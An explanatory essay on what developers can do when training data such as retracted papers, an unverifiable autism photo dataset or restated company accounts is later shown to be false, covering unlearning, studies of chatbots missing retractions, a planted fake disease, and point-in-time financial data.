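# What models should do when historical training data is later revealed to be fraudulent

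## What does it mean for training data to turn out fraudulent?

Machine-learning models learn from existing records, such as company accounts, scientific papers, news reports and labeled photographs. Some of these records later prove false. Investigators find that a company invented its sales, a journal retracts a paper (formally withdraws it but leaves it visible), or a newspaper takes back a story. Anyone who opens the original afterwards can see a warning. But a model trained on the record before the warning appeared keeps what it learned, and its developer has to decide whether to repair the model and what would count as a repair.

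*Ground truth* is the record that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. *Invalidated data* is training data that developers once treated as ground truth but whose source has since been retracted, restated, corrected or shown to be fabricated.

### How a record becomes weights

A model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is the procedure that sets them. Take a model that sorts photographs. The training program feeds in a photograph, compares the model's output with the label that a person gave it, and computes a loss, a number that grows with the size of the mistake. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For an input x with label y, the new weights are

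w′ = w − η ∇L(w; x, y)

where L is the loss, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and η is a small step size. The program repeats this across the whole collection, usually taking the records in batches.

A language model learns in the same way, except that the labels come from the text itself. The model predicts the next word, and the word that actually comes next in the document serves as y. Training on a document that says "the drug reduced symptoms" makes that continuation and others like it a little more probable, and no step checks whether the claim is true.

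Nobody can simply take a record back out of a trained model, because each step in the formula starts from the weights left by all the earlier steps, and the effect of one paper mixes with the effects of everything after it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a database, where an operator can find an entry and delete it. The weights contain no such entry. When engineers talk about removing data from a model, they typically mean training a new model without that data. Journals have an easier job because they can label an individual article. Under the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' guidance, *Scientific Misconduct*, a retracted article stays in public view with a clear label.

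Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous, loosely filtered body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as medical questions with approved answers. Work after the initial training accounts for a growing part of recent progress, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A false record can enter at either stage, but it usually has more influence in fine-tuning, where it may be one of a few thousand examples rather than one of billions of documents.

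Every model also has a training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, point out that cutoffs are fixed while science keeps correcting itself. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, collected 1,330 retracted clinical trials and found a median of 21 months between publication and retraction. For a quarter of the trials, the gap was more than seven years. If a model's cutoff fell within that gap, its training data included the trial as sound work.

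Even if a paper is retracted before a model's training cutoff, the training data may not mention the retraction. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimated that one public collection of papers for training language models contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that the retraction is not mentioned anywhere in the collection for 79% of them.

### Fraud, error and supersession

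The Office of Research Integrity, the US body that handles misconduct in federally funded health research, defines fabrication as making up data or results. It defines falsification as manipulating materials or equipment, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research. Neither definition covers honest error. To distinguish error from misconduct, the office's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) advises institutions to go back to the raw data, check whether the problem occurred once or is part of a pattern, and ask whether most of the errors push the data towards the hypothesis.

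An honest error can be as simple as a wrong word. Gracia's examples include the French text of a European directive, which required employers to keep certain records for at least one year before it was corrected to require two.

A wrong number changes a model's weights in the same way whether its author invented it or made a mistake. But the difference matters to the developer who has to clean up the data. An honest error often affects only one table, while fabrication casts doubt on the rest of an author's work. Under the ICMJE guidance, editors cannot assume that a fraudulent author's earlier work is valid. So a developer who learns of one proven fraud should search more of the training data than a misprint would require.

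Superseded data is different again. A census figure from 2010 was right in 2010, and a treatment guideline may have been the best reading of the evidence until a larger trial was published. Paul and colleagues group retracted, disproven and updated claims together as obsolete knowledge that a model should be able to forget. Treating outdated claims this way seems too blunt. A superseded record is still true of its date, and removing it would leave a model with less historical information and no more accurate about the present.

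### Retracted does not mean false

Most retraction notices do not allege invented data. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched to the training collection, 27% of notices cited errors or unreliable results, 22% a paper mill (a business that sells manuscripts) or manipulated peer review, 17% duplicated or manipulated images, 11% plagiarism and 10% duplicate publication. Only 7% cited falsification or fabrication of data. The 7% figure probably understates fraud, because paper-mill products and doctored images often involve fabrication but are counted separately, and some notices give hardly any reason. However, a plagiarised paper may report a sound result that belongs to someone else. Nancy Chescheir, who chairs the Committee on Publication Ethics, told Retraction Watch in *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* that mass retractions sometimes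 include authors who had no part in the fraud.

A retraction can remove a reason to believe that a treatment works without supplying evidence that it fails, as happened with a trial of folinic acid, also called leucovorin. Panda, Sharawat and colleagues gave 77 autistic children the drug or a placebo for 24 weeks, and reported in September 2024 that the drug reduced symptoms. Two paediatricians then noticed that numbers in the tables did not add up. According to the *Retraction Note* (2026), a statistical review could not reproduce the results from the trial's own dataset, and the editor no longer had confidence in the conclusions but invited the researchers to submit a revised version. Panda attributed the problem to unintentional statistical errors, as López Lloreda (2026) reported in *Largest leucovorin-autism trial retracted*. Only four other randomised trials have tested the drug in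 autistic people, and the psychologist Dorothy Bishop called the quality of the research uniformly poor.

A paper also contains much besides its main claim, including the trial's design, the background, and the findings of earlier work. Paul and colleagues accounted for this in their experiments by requiring a model to lose a paper's claims but keep its contextual information.

Xu and colleagues recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, without the retracted ones. The pooled effect changed direction in 8.4% of them and gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%. About four in five kept both. This is only weak evidence that the retracted trials were right, because they typically made up just a sixth of the pooled trials and the rest could support the conclusion without them. Where retracted trials dominated, conclusions did fail. For example, a comparison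 of two anti-nausea drugs, droperidol and granisetron, pooled 19 trials and found a significant difference, with a risk ratio of 1.36. The three trials left after the removals gave a ratio of 0.94, with no significant difference.

### Where the bad data sits

The same false fact does different damage depending on which part of the training process it entered. There are four places to look.

Input values are the figures or images from which a model makes its prediction. Suppose a lender trains a model to predict bankruptcy from reported sales, debts and cash, and one of the bankrupt companies had invented its sales. The outcome in the training data is correct, because the company did fail. But the example shows strong sales followed by collapse, so the model learns to give sales too little weight.

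In 2019 a retired engineer, Gerald Piosenka, downloaded more than 2,900 photographs of children's faces from the web and posted them as a dataset, half labelled autistic and half not. Researchers trained neural networks to predict these labels. Bishop pointed out in The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* that nobody can confirm any of the labels, because the dataset does not identify the children. Springer Nature decided to retract 38 publications that relied on the dataset. Copies had meanwhile spread to other accounts, and at least 90 publications cite some version of it.

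How far the damage reaches depends on what is wrong with the data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) deliberately corrupted training data in two ways. In one test, they whitened a small patch of pixels in some images and gave them all the same false label, which affects a model's answers only when the patch appears. In the other, they left the images unchanged but swapped the labels on half of the cats and dogs, which puts the model's answers about every cat and dog in doubt.

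Fraudulent data is harder to isolate in pretraining text, which has no separate column for values or labels and repeats the same claim across many documents. Xu and colleagues traced 312 of the retracted trials they studied into 847 systematic reviews. The trials had distorted the conclusions of 68 of those reviews, and the team traced those conclusions into 157 clinical guideline documents. If a developer deletes the original paper, the reviews and guidelines remain in the training data.

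The fourth place is the test set, the records that developers hold back from training to measure the finished model. If one of these records has been invalidated, a model that repeats its false answer scores higher on it than a model that has been successfully corrected. If a team had tested its autism classifier on held-out photographs from Piosenka's collection, a high score would have shown only that the model agreed with labels nobody could verify. Developers therefore need to correct the test set before using it to judge a repair.

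### Three goals of repair

"Fixing" a model can mean at least three things, and they conflict.

One goal is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. If A is the training procedure, S the full training data and F the forget set (the data whose influence should be removed), the target is the model A(S \ F), the result of training on everything except F. Engineers often call retraining from scratch the "gold standard" for this reason. Bogen and colleagues keep the term in quotation marks because a model trained without the data can still produce outputs that resemble the data. The goal comes from privacy law, where the data are usually accurate and a person wants them removed.

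Another is a model that retains the claim together with the fact that its publisher withdrew it. A doctor whose patient has read about a miracle cure needs both pieces of information, and a model that was never trained on the trial cannot provide them.

The remaining goal is a model whose predictions are simply correct. Goel and colleagues measure it as the accuracy on the affected domain D, meaning the kinds of input on which the bad data caused mistakes:

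Acc = P(M(x) = y | x ∈ D)

where M(x) is the repaired model's answer and y is the true one. How the model gets there is irrelevant. Deleting sound private data tends to cost accuracy, they note, whereas deleting corrupt data ought to improve it. But developers seldom find all the corrupt data, and a model retrained without the part they found still learns from the rest.

One withdrawn drug trial shows how the goals can diverge. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, an Egyptian team posted a trial of the antiparasitic drug ivermectin that reported a fall of more than 90% in deaths. It was among the largest trials of the drug at the time and, according to *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19*, it skewed every meta-analysis that included it. The preprint server Research Square withdrew the manuscript in July 2021, citing evidence of plagiarism and anomalies in the dataset,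 as Cruciani recounts in *Correction*. A later review of phase III trials, *Efficacy of Ivermectin, Chloroquine/Hydroxychloroquine, and Azithromycin in Managing COVID-19*, reports that most studies found no significant benefit. Suppose three repaired models are now asked whether ivermectin reduces deaths from COVID-19.

| Goal of the repair | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| As if the model had never seen the trial | Yes, several published reviews report fewer deaths. |
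| Knows the claim and its withdrawal | A large trial reported over 90% fewer deaths, but the server withdrew it over plagiarism and data anomalies. |
| Simply correct | Most studies found no significant benefit, though many were of low quality. |

The first answer is the worst of the three, even though the developer did exactly what the goal required, because removing the trial left in place the reviews that pooled it. The second is accurate about the trial but doesn't answer the medical question. The third answers that question as far as the evidence allows, but it doesn't help a reader who has the withdrawn paper. For folinic acid, even the third goal has no settled answer to aim for yet, so the correct response is that nobody knows.

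Which goal should come first depends on the use. Models that assess companies learn from accounts that the companies may later restate (reissue because the originals were materially wrong), and for these models correct predictions matter most. For an assistant trained on retracted science, the second goal matters more, because its users will encounter the withdrawn papers elsewhere. The same holds for news reports that editors have corrected or withdrawn. Developers in all three fields have five remedies. They can trace the affected training data, retrain without it, or try unlearning, which adjusts the existing model's weights to remove the data's influence. They can also teach the model the correction through further training, or have it check its sources when it answers. Retraining and unlearning both aim to produce a model equivalent to one never trained on the data, and both depend on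 tracing to identify what to remove. With the other two remedies, users can learn from the model's answers that a claim has been withdrawn, provided that somebody recorded the withdrawal where the model can find it.

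## What do language models know about retracted science?

To test whether a language model can report a paper's retraction along with its claim, researchers need it to answer from its weights alone. A product that also searches the web may find a retraction notice that its model never learned.

### Judging papers and their claims

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, picked papers whose problems were especially likely to appear in a model's training data. They started with 56,705 articles listed as retracted or questionable in the bibliographic database Scopus or in a database of retractions. They ranked these by mentions in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, and took the top 250, of which 217 had usable abstracts. Journals had retracted most of the 217, and the others had drawn corrections, formal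 expressions of concern or public criticism.

In September 2024 the team gave each title and abstract to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked for a rating on the four-point scale that the UK uses to assess university research. They repeated each request 30 times because the answers vary. None of the resulting 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. For 73% of the papers, the average score fell between 3 ("internationally excellent") and 4 ("world leading"). The reports on the 27 lowest-scoring papers mostly described them as weak or unoriginal, and none identified the fault that had raised concerns about them.

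A rating is an indirect test, since a model might have learned of a retraction without mentioning it. So the team also condensed each of 61 retracted papers into a single statement, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked the model ten times whether each statement was true. They left out papers that journals had retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical breaches, because those retractions cast no doubt on the findings.

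| GPT-4o mini's answer | Share of 610 answers |
|---|---|
| True or probably true | 43.8% |
| In line with research | 9.5% |
| Partly true | 13.0% |
| Debated or uncertain | 11.0% |
| Not established or not supported | 21.6% |
| False | 1.1% |

About two thirds of the answers were favourable, and for 12 statements the model answered "true" all ten times. It endorsed, for example, the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. The only fossil of that species is a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012, more than a decade before the model's training cutoff.

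The two-thirds figure is harder to interpret. As the folinic acid trial showed, a claim can be true even if the paper behind it fails. The team also didn't ask the same questions about claims from intact papers, so the test can't show whether retraction made the model more sceptical. Five statements, however, drew doubtful answers all ten times, and three of those concerned COVID-19 (ivermectin, face masks and vaccination). Thelwall and colleagues allow that the model may have picked up the doubts from the huge public argument over these subjects, or that OpenAI may have trained it to be careful about public health.

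### Asking outright

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) took the 161 papers from the same collection that journals had retracted before October 2023. He asked three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without web access, whether each paper had been retracted. The models' training cutoffs were all at least nine months after October 2023.

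OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%). All three recognised the same 14 papers, whereas independent random guesses at those rates would be expected to overlap on fewer than one, so the models had learned something about particular papers.

The models had learned little about the retractions. When they gave detailed reasons for a retraction, the reasons were usually wrong, as were nearly all the volume numbers. Gemma 3 attributed the retraction of a paper on near-ambient superconductivity to fabricated data and poor reproducibility. The journal's notice instead concerned the origin of the materials, the measurements and how the researchers had processed the data. A model could produce an answer like Gemma's from a loose association between a famous paper and a scandal, without any memory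 of the notice.

However, the recognition rates may understate what the weights contain. Thelwall's prompt told the models to answer from the title and abstract, and in many of the wrong answers they reported only that the text gave no sign of a retraction. A model that followed the instruction literally would only look for a label in the abstract. A differently worded question might have led the models to recognize more retractions.

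Thelwall also checked for false alarms on 34,070 unretracted articles from eight journals published by MDPI. Given only titles and abstracts, the models wrongly declared an article retracted 28 times, against about 48,800 correct answers. Given the full text, they did so 55 times, though roughly half of the full-text runs produced no usable answer. One model made up a complete retraction notice for a sound mathematics article, with the wrong journal name and a false accusation of copying.

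A model's own assessment of a paper's faults is a poor substitute for a missing notice. When Thelwall asked the same models whether the MDPI articles contained clear methodological errors, they answered yes for 58% to nearly 100% of the articles, depending on the model and the journal. Because the models reported errors in most of the articles, their answers are no help in finding fraudulent ones.

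Users cannot tell which of a model's retraction claims are mistaken, which complicates Thelwall's conclusion that they can safely ignore the mistaken ones. Suppose that journals have retracted 200 papers out of 100,000. A model that recognises 15% of retractions would find 30, and at the false-alarm rate for titles and abstracts it would wrongly flag about 57 other papers. A flagged paper would then have roughly a one-in-three chance of being retracted, compared with one in 500 for papers in general. The real odds are probably lower, because the 15% comes from famous papers. A flag would still be a good reason to open the journal's page, but not to discard the paper unread.

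### Intact papers by a discredited author

Ordinary MDPI articles are an easy control group because nothing about them suggests a retraction. Konradin Metze, a researcher at the State University of Campinas in Brazil, and his colleagues chose a harder control group for their test, which they built around the German anaesthetist Joachim Boldt. *Fate of Articles That Warranted Retraction Due to Ethical Concerns* recounts that in 2011 a state medical association told journals that 88 of Boldt's articles lacked ethics approval.

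Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a study that gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which ones journals had retracted. The list contained Boldt's 50 most cited retracted papers, his 50 most cited unretracted papers, and 32 papers by other researchers named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly identified almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers and about 4.5% of the other researchers' papers as retracted.

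The gap between 18% and 4.5% suggests that the models associated retraction with Boldt himself as well as with particular papers. Thelwall's false-alarm rate was far lower, perhaps partly because he gave the models no author names. Some of the suspicion was reasonable, because journals are still withdrawing Boldt's work (240 papers by the time of Retraction Watch's *Now, 240*) and may yet withdraw a few of the "intact" papers. Still, the chatbots reported retractions that had not taken place, which misinforms a reader who asks whether a journal has retracted a paper.

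The chatbots' answers also changed over time. When the researchers retested seven of them after three months, some replies had become hedges, such as calling a paper "worth double-checking". Metze considers such hedging useless in practice. Hedging would be useful if the chatbots did it mainly for retracted papers, but the reported results don't show whether they did. Several of these products can also search the web, so the test doesn't isolate what the models learned in training.

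### Using a retracted paper without being asked about it

People who ask a chatbot about a treatment or a scan mostly don't ask about retractions, but the answer can still draw on a retracted paper. Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, and his team asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. The answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025).

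*AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, on stem-cell research, that Gu's group ran after its small sample of 21 papers. They turned the conclusions of 93 retracted papers into questions of the form "Which study concludes that ...?" and asked three chatbots. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted papers and pointed out the retraction in a little over 60% of those. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, used retracted papers in 69 answers and recognised the retraction in 32 of them. DeepSeek-v3 used only one retracted paper, but it invented references in 82 of its 93 answers. None of the chatbots called any of 20 unretracted papers retracted.

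ChatGPT did much better here than the open-weight models in Thelwall's test. The most likely reason is that Yao and colleagues asked for a particular study. Databases often put "retracted" in front of a withdrawn paper's title, so a model that recalled the title might also recall the label. ChatGPT may also have searched the web, since it supplied links to articles in part of the experiment.

All of the closed models in these tests, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and the chatbots in Metze's 2025 test, have since had successors, as have DeepSeek-v3 and Grok 3. Their exact rates therefore don't describe the newest models. The results for GPT-OSS, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek R1 will stay relevant for longer, because anyone who downloaded those models can keep running the same weights. Web search has not removed the problem. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* reports that ChatGPT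 5, the best of nine freely available AI tools, handled only 8 of 15 retracted papers correctly.

### Why the retraction goes missing

Training cutoffs explain very little of this, since only eight of the 217 papers in the first test drew their first serious criticism after GPT-4o mini's cutoff. Models do learn the claims themselves. Paul and colleagues found that OLMo, an open model, exactly answered 85% to 88% of questions about claims from retracted papers, although the researchers had screened the questions with the same model beforehand.

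Models understand what a retraction is, and they generally respond to the label if it is in the text they are given. Thelwall and colleagues suggested that ChatGPT might not fully grasp the meaning of a retraction notice, but their own experiment contains evidence against this. For two papers, they accidentally submitted the notice in place of the abstract, and GPT-4o mini gave these average scores of 1.01 and 1.13, close to the bottom of the scale. In Thelwall's later test, three of the MDPI articles turned out to have "RETRACTED" in their titles. Given the full text, the models answered correctly in eight of nine cases.

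A better explanation is that the claim appears in far more documents than its withdrawal does. If a hundred documents repeat a finding and one withdraws it, the finding has about a hundred times as many chances to affect the weights. Later papers add to the imbalance because they often cite retracted work approvingly. *Post retraction citations in context* follows a 2007 article on oxidative stress that the journal retracted for plagiarism after ten months. The article went on to collect over a hundred citations. Of the most recent, all 11 that could be read were positive. The plagiarised text may well have been sound, so those citations needn't have spread anything false. But a model trained on them would get little evidence that the journal had retracted the article.

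Notices are also hard to connect to the papers they concern. Many publishers issue them as separate articles, researchers leave copies of the original on other websites, and journals use varied labels, including "erratum" and "expression of concern", as MIT Technology Review reports. A notice often gives a paper's title and the reason for the retraction without restating the finding. A question about green coffee and obesity would then share few words with the notice retracting the green coffee study. Thelwall suggests that models either lose the information about retractions or store it in a way that makes it seldom retrievable from a title and abstract.

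If retraction notices are too rare, adding more copies of them to the training data should help. If the notice is in the weights but unconnected to the claim, documents that state the claim and its retraction together would help more than extra copies. These tests can't distinguish the two explanations, because the researchers looked only at answers. OLMo would be a good place to start, since its training text is public, so researchers could count how often each notice appears in it.

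The COVID-19 statements fit the first explanation, since the refutations of ivermectin made the news. But all the papers in Thelwall's tests were prominent, and the models still missed most of the retractions. That may be because the team measured attention of every kind, so a paper could count as prominent because of enthusiasm it received long before anyone found the fault.

### An invented disease

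Nobody knows exactly what a model's training data contained about a retracted paper. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, avoided part of that problem by inventing a disease and publishing fake evidence for it. The disease, bixonimania, was a pink discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints about it.

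The preprints contain plenty of clues that they are fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), by the fictitious Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, reports a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". It also sorts the participants into skin types Q and Z, although the medical scale runs from I to VI.

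Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that a chatbot would first suggest conjunctivitis and allergies, and would suggest bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

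Osmanovic Thunström presents the experiment as a demonstration of how false records pass from the web into training data, but the dates make that doubtful for the earliest answers. Developers usually need months to train and release a model, and the second preprint appeared on 6 May 2024, after the April answers. Copilot and Gemini more likely found the blog posts or the first preprint through live web search. Later answers could have come from training data or search. Settling the matter would require testing a model with no web access and a later training cutoff.

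The bixonimania case shows how little text it takes for a model to repeat a false claim when nothing contradicts it. A false claim about conjunctivitis competes with thousands of medical pages, but in early 2024 the only pages about bixonimania were the planted ones. A fraudulent paper on an obscure molecule is similarly unlikely to be contradicted, because few other researchers will have written about the molecule.

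The fake disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes, described bixonimania in one sentence of its discussion as an emerging form of the condition. Osmanovic Thunström says this mention made chatbots treat the disease as more credible, though she gives no measurements. *Cureus* has since retracted the paper.

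The preprint server didn't withdraw the second preprint until 10 April 2026, almost two years after posting it. Anyone who collected the page before then got a version of *Bixonimania* with no warning. But by the time of the withdrawal, the hoax was famous enough to have its own Wikipedia page. A model trained on today's web will probably encounter bixonimania mostly as a story about a hoax, which is a better outcome than is usual for retracted papers.

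### Classifiers trained on discredited photographs

Language models can at least generate a statement that a journal withdrew a paper, but many scientific models output only a label or a number. For example, the neural networks trained on Gerald Piosenka's photographs of children, whose autism labels nobody can verify, output only "autistic" or "not autistic", so their output cannot indicate that the training data has been discredited.

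Piosenka took the photographs of autistic children from websites about autism and those of the other children from across the internet, as Becker's Behavioral Health reports in *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset*. The networks could therefore have scored well by picking up differences in how the two groups of websites chose and edited their pictures, rather than by detecting autism. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop also told The Transmitter that poses, expressions and lighting vary so much across the photographs that they would hide any real facial difference.

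Publishers have dealt with the papers more thoroughly than usual. Springer Nature decided to remove all but one of its 38 affected publications from view, leaving only the retraction note and basic details such as the title and authors. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers has attached expressions of concern to 25 articles, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. Several papers from other publishers remain available without a retraction.

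The dataset itself was harder to withdraw. Kaggle, the Google-owned site that first hosted it, had taken it down by May 2022 for breaking its terms. Piosenka then put the files on Google Drive and posted the link on Kaggle, where other users had uploaded what appeared to be copies. Those copies disappeared only after The Transmitter contacted Google and Piosenka for comment.

None of these steps changes a network that has already been trained. The Transmitter names no clinic or product that uses one, so patients may not have been harmed. But the owner of such a network could not repair it by correcting the labels, because nobody can look up the children's diagnoses. Gail Alvares, who studies autism at the Kids Research Institute Australia, told The Transmitter that the research question needs a large, controlled set of photographs, taken with consent, of children for whom clinicians have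 confirmed or ruled out a diagnosis. The owner would have to start again with data like that or withdraw the network.

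## How should financial models handle restated accounts?

A company that restates its accounts usually publishes the correct figures, whereas nobody could supply correct diagnoses for the children in Gerald Piosenka's photographs. But replacing the false figures in the training data with the correct ones makes the data worse for some models. A model of share prices needs the false figures because investors traded on them, and a fraud detector can learn what false accounts look like only from the uncorrected versions. Developers therefore need to keep both sets of figures and the date the correction became public.

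### Reissued and revised accounts

*Assessing Materiality* (2022), by staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, describes two ways that US-listed companies correct past accounts. If an error was material to the old accounts, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important, the company must reissue them. This is a "Big R" restatement. If the error was immaterial to the old accounts, but correcting it or leaving it alone would materially affect the current year's, the company may revise the old figures when it next prints them beside the new ones. This is a "little r" restatement.

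A company that makes a Big R restatement must file a public notice (Item 4.02 of Form 8-K) that investors should no longer rely on the old accounts. A little r restatement needs no such notice, according to Audit Analytics' guide *Using the Restatements database*. Little r restatements grew from about 35% of all restatements in 2005 to nearly 76% in 2020. A developer who relied only on the notices to find restatements in 2020 would have missed about three quarters of them.

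Most of the missed restatements were presumably minor, but SEC staff had doubts about the classification because they had seen companies present analyses that seemed biased towards finding an error immaterial. Companies have a motive to do this, since a Big R restatement can cost executives part of their pay. Developers should therefore check how much a figure changed as well as which category the company chose.

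Neither kind of restatement proves fraud. Accounting errors include slips in arithmetic and misapplied rules, so a fraud label needs evidence of its own.

### One false figure in three models

Suppose that in March 2021 a company reports revenue of $100 million for 2020. In March 2023 it admits that $30 million of those sales never happened and restates the figure to $70 million. Its revenue for 2019, which nobody disputes, was $80 million.

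A model that predicts how share prices respond to company results should be trained on the $100 million originally reported, because investors reacted to that figure. If analysts had expected $90 million, the company appeared to beat expectations by $10 million, and its shares rose. Training on the restated $70 million would pair a $20 million shortfall with a rise in the share price, and the model would learn that investors reward bad news.

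Investors do seem to take false figures at face value at first. *Do Investors See through Mistakes in Reported Earnings?* (Bardos, Golec and Harding, 2011) studied companies that later restated at least one annual report. When these companies first announced their earnings, investors valued the false part of a favourable surprise as highly as the genuine part. However, investors anticipated the downward restatements, so the share price in the example might begin to fall before March 2023.

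A model of true growth needs the restated figure of $70 million. Revenue fell by 12.5% in 2020, although the company reported growth of 25%. But the restated figure should be used only to calculate the outcome that the model learns to predict. If the model is meant to make its forecast in 2022, its inputs should still include the reported $100 million, because that was the best figure available then.

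A fraud detector should be trained on the original $100 million sales figure, relabeled as fraudulent. If customers paid the company $68 million in cash during 2020, sales in the original accounts exceed cash receipts by $32 million, the kind of pattern a detector should learn. In the restated accounts, the gap is only $2 million. A detector trained on those accounts with the label "fraud" would learn to flag ordinary companies. It would also be no help in practice, because the accounts it has to assess have not yet been corrected.

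| Model | 2020 revenue it should use | What it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Market reaction | $100m | The change in share price in March 2021 |
| True growth | $70m as the outcome, $100m as an input before March 2023 | Growth of −12.5% |
| Fraud detector | $100m | "Fraud", once the fraud is public |

Deleting the company from the training data would also weaken the fraud detector, because proven frauds are scarce. Training on false accounts can teach a bankruptcy model to rely less on reported sales, and lenders may even want to keep some of that effect, because some loan applicants will also have invented their sales.

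### How databases leak the future

Researchers usually test a financial model by running it on past data, which they call backtesting. The test is fair only if the model is limited to information that was available at the time. Later information introduces look-ahead bias.

A database that overwrites old figures causes this bias even if the researcher makes no mistake. Suppose the database has replaced the company's original revenue figure of $100 million with $70 million, and a researcher backtests a rule that avoids companies with shrinking revenue. The backtest excludes the company in June 2021 and so avoids the fall in its share price when the true figure is revealed. A real investor following the same rule in June 2021 would have seen 25% growth and kept the shares.

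Many researchers take the latest version of the data and delay it by a few months to allow for the time companies take to publish. S&P Global's *Point in time relevance for APAC markets* (2019) uses a restated quarter at ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, to show that the delay is a poor substitute for the original data. In the example above, the delay changes when the model receives the revenue for 2020, but the figure is still $70 million. S&P Global sells the alternative, point-in-time data, which preserves what was known on each date. Its commercial interest doesn't weaken the argument, which anyone can check with that example. LSEG's *Backtest your portfolio performance* describes a competing product that keeps preliminary, original, restated and final figures and never overwrites them.

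Even the earliest figure in a database may differ from the one the company filed, because data companies rearrange accounts into standard categories. *Lost in standardization* compares companies' filings with Compustat, a database that accounting researchers use heavily. The discrepancies were larger for companies with complex accounts, and they changed the conclusions of research in four areas. Taking the original figure from the filing is safer.

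### A record with three fields

A developer can store the example in three fields:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value as first reported | $100m |
| Value as restated | $70m |
| Date the change became known | 15 March 2023 |

Call these v₀, v₁ and d. In a backtest set on date t, the model may see

v(t) = v₀ if t < d, and v₁ if t ≥ d

The same record serves all three models, since each can ask for the version it needs. (The date of the original announcement matters as well, because nobody knew the revenue for 2020 on the last day of 2020, but most databases already store it.)

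Companies often withdraw a figure before they can replace it. Audit Analytics' *Long-Term Capital Market Consequences of Financial Restatements* excluded 513 restatements in which the company filed its new accounts on the day of the announcement. After a few other exclusions, 966 remained in which the two dates differed. Between those dates, the accurate entry is "$100 million, withdrawn", with the restated field empty. Like a reader of the retracted folinic acid trial, the developer then knows that the result is unreliable but not what the right result would be. Some companies leave the stock exchange without ever revealing how much the restatement changed, so their restated field has to stay empty.

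A finding of fraud needs a separate date, because it may come long after the restatement or not at all. Commercial databases can supply much of this information. Audit Analytics, for example, records the period affected, the date of disclosure, the effect on income and whether the SEC was involved.

### Fraud labels that arrive years late

The date of a label matters as much as the date of a figure. The fraud detector in *Detecting Accounting Frauds in Publicly Traded US Firms* (Bao, Ke and colleagues, 2020) was the subject of a long dispute over label dates.

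*Critique of an Article on Machine Learning* (Walker 2021) examines a study that took its fraud labels from SEC enforcement releases, which describe a company's accounting fraud and typically order a restatement. Walker counts 146,045 company-years in the data from 1991 to 2014, of which only 964 (0.7%) belonged to the 413 fraud cases.

Earlier fraud detectors mostly applied logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to a few financial ratios. Bao and colleagues instead gave 28 raw accounting figures, such as sales, inventories and total assets, to RUSBoost, an ensemble method that combines many decision trees. Each tree is trained on a sample that leaves out most of the honest companies, so that the rare frauds make up a larger share of it.

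The team trained the ensemble detector on accounts from 1991 to 2001, ranked companies' 2003 accounts by how suspicious they looked, and checked the top 1%, about 60 companies, against the SEC's cases. They left a two-year gap because frauds take time to discover. They repeated the test for each year to 2008. The detector found 16 fraudulent company-years, while the best older model, a logistic regression by Patricia Dechow and colleagues, found nine.

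Some frauds lasted long enough to appear in both the training and test years, despite the gap between them. Delphi, a maker of car parts, misstated its accounts from 2000 to 2004. If the training data labels Delphi's accounts for 2000 and 2001 as fraud, a flexible model can learn to recognise Delphi and flag it again in 2003 without learning anything general about fraud. Nobody in 2003 could have had that label from the SEC, which issued its release in 2006.

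Bao and colleagues recognized this danger and recoded the training years of all frauds that spanned the training and test periods as non-fraud, acknowledging that this might introduce errors into the training data. The recoded label is false for Delphi, but it is the right label for a backtest because it is what a researcher relying on SEC releases would have recorded in 2003.

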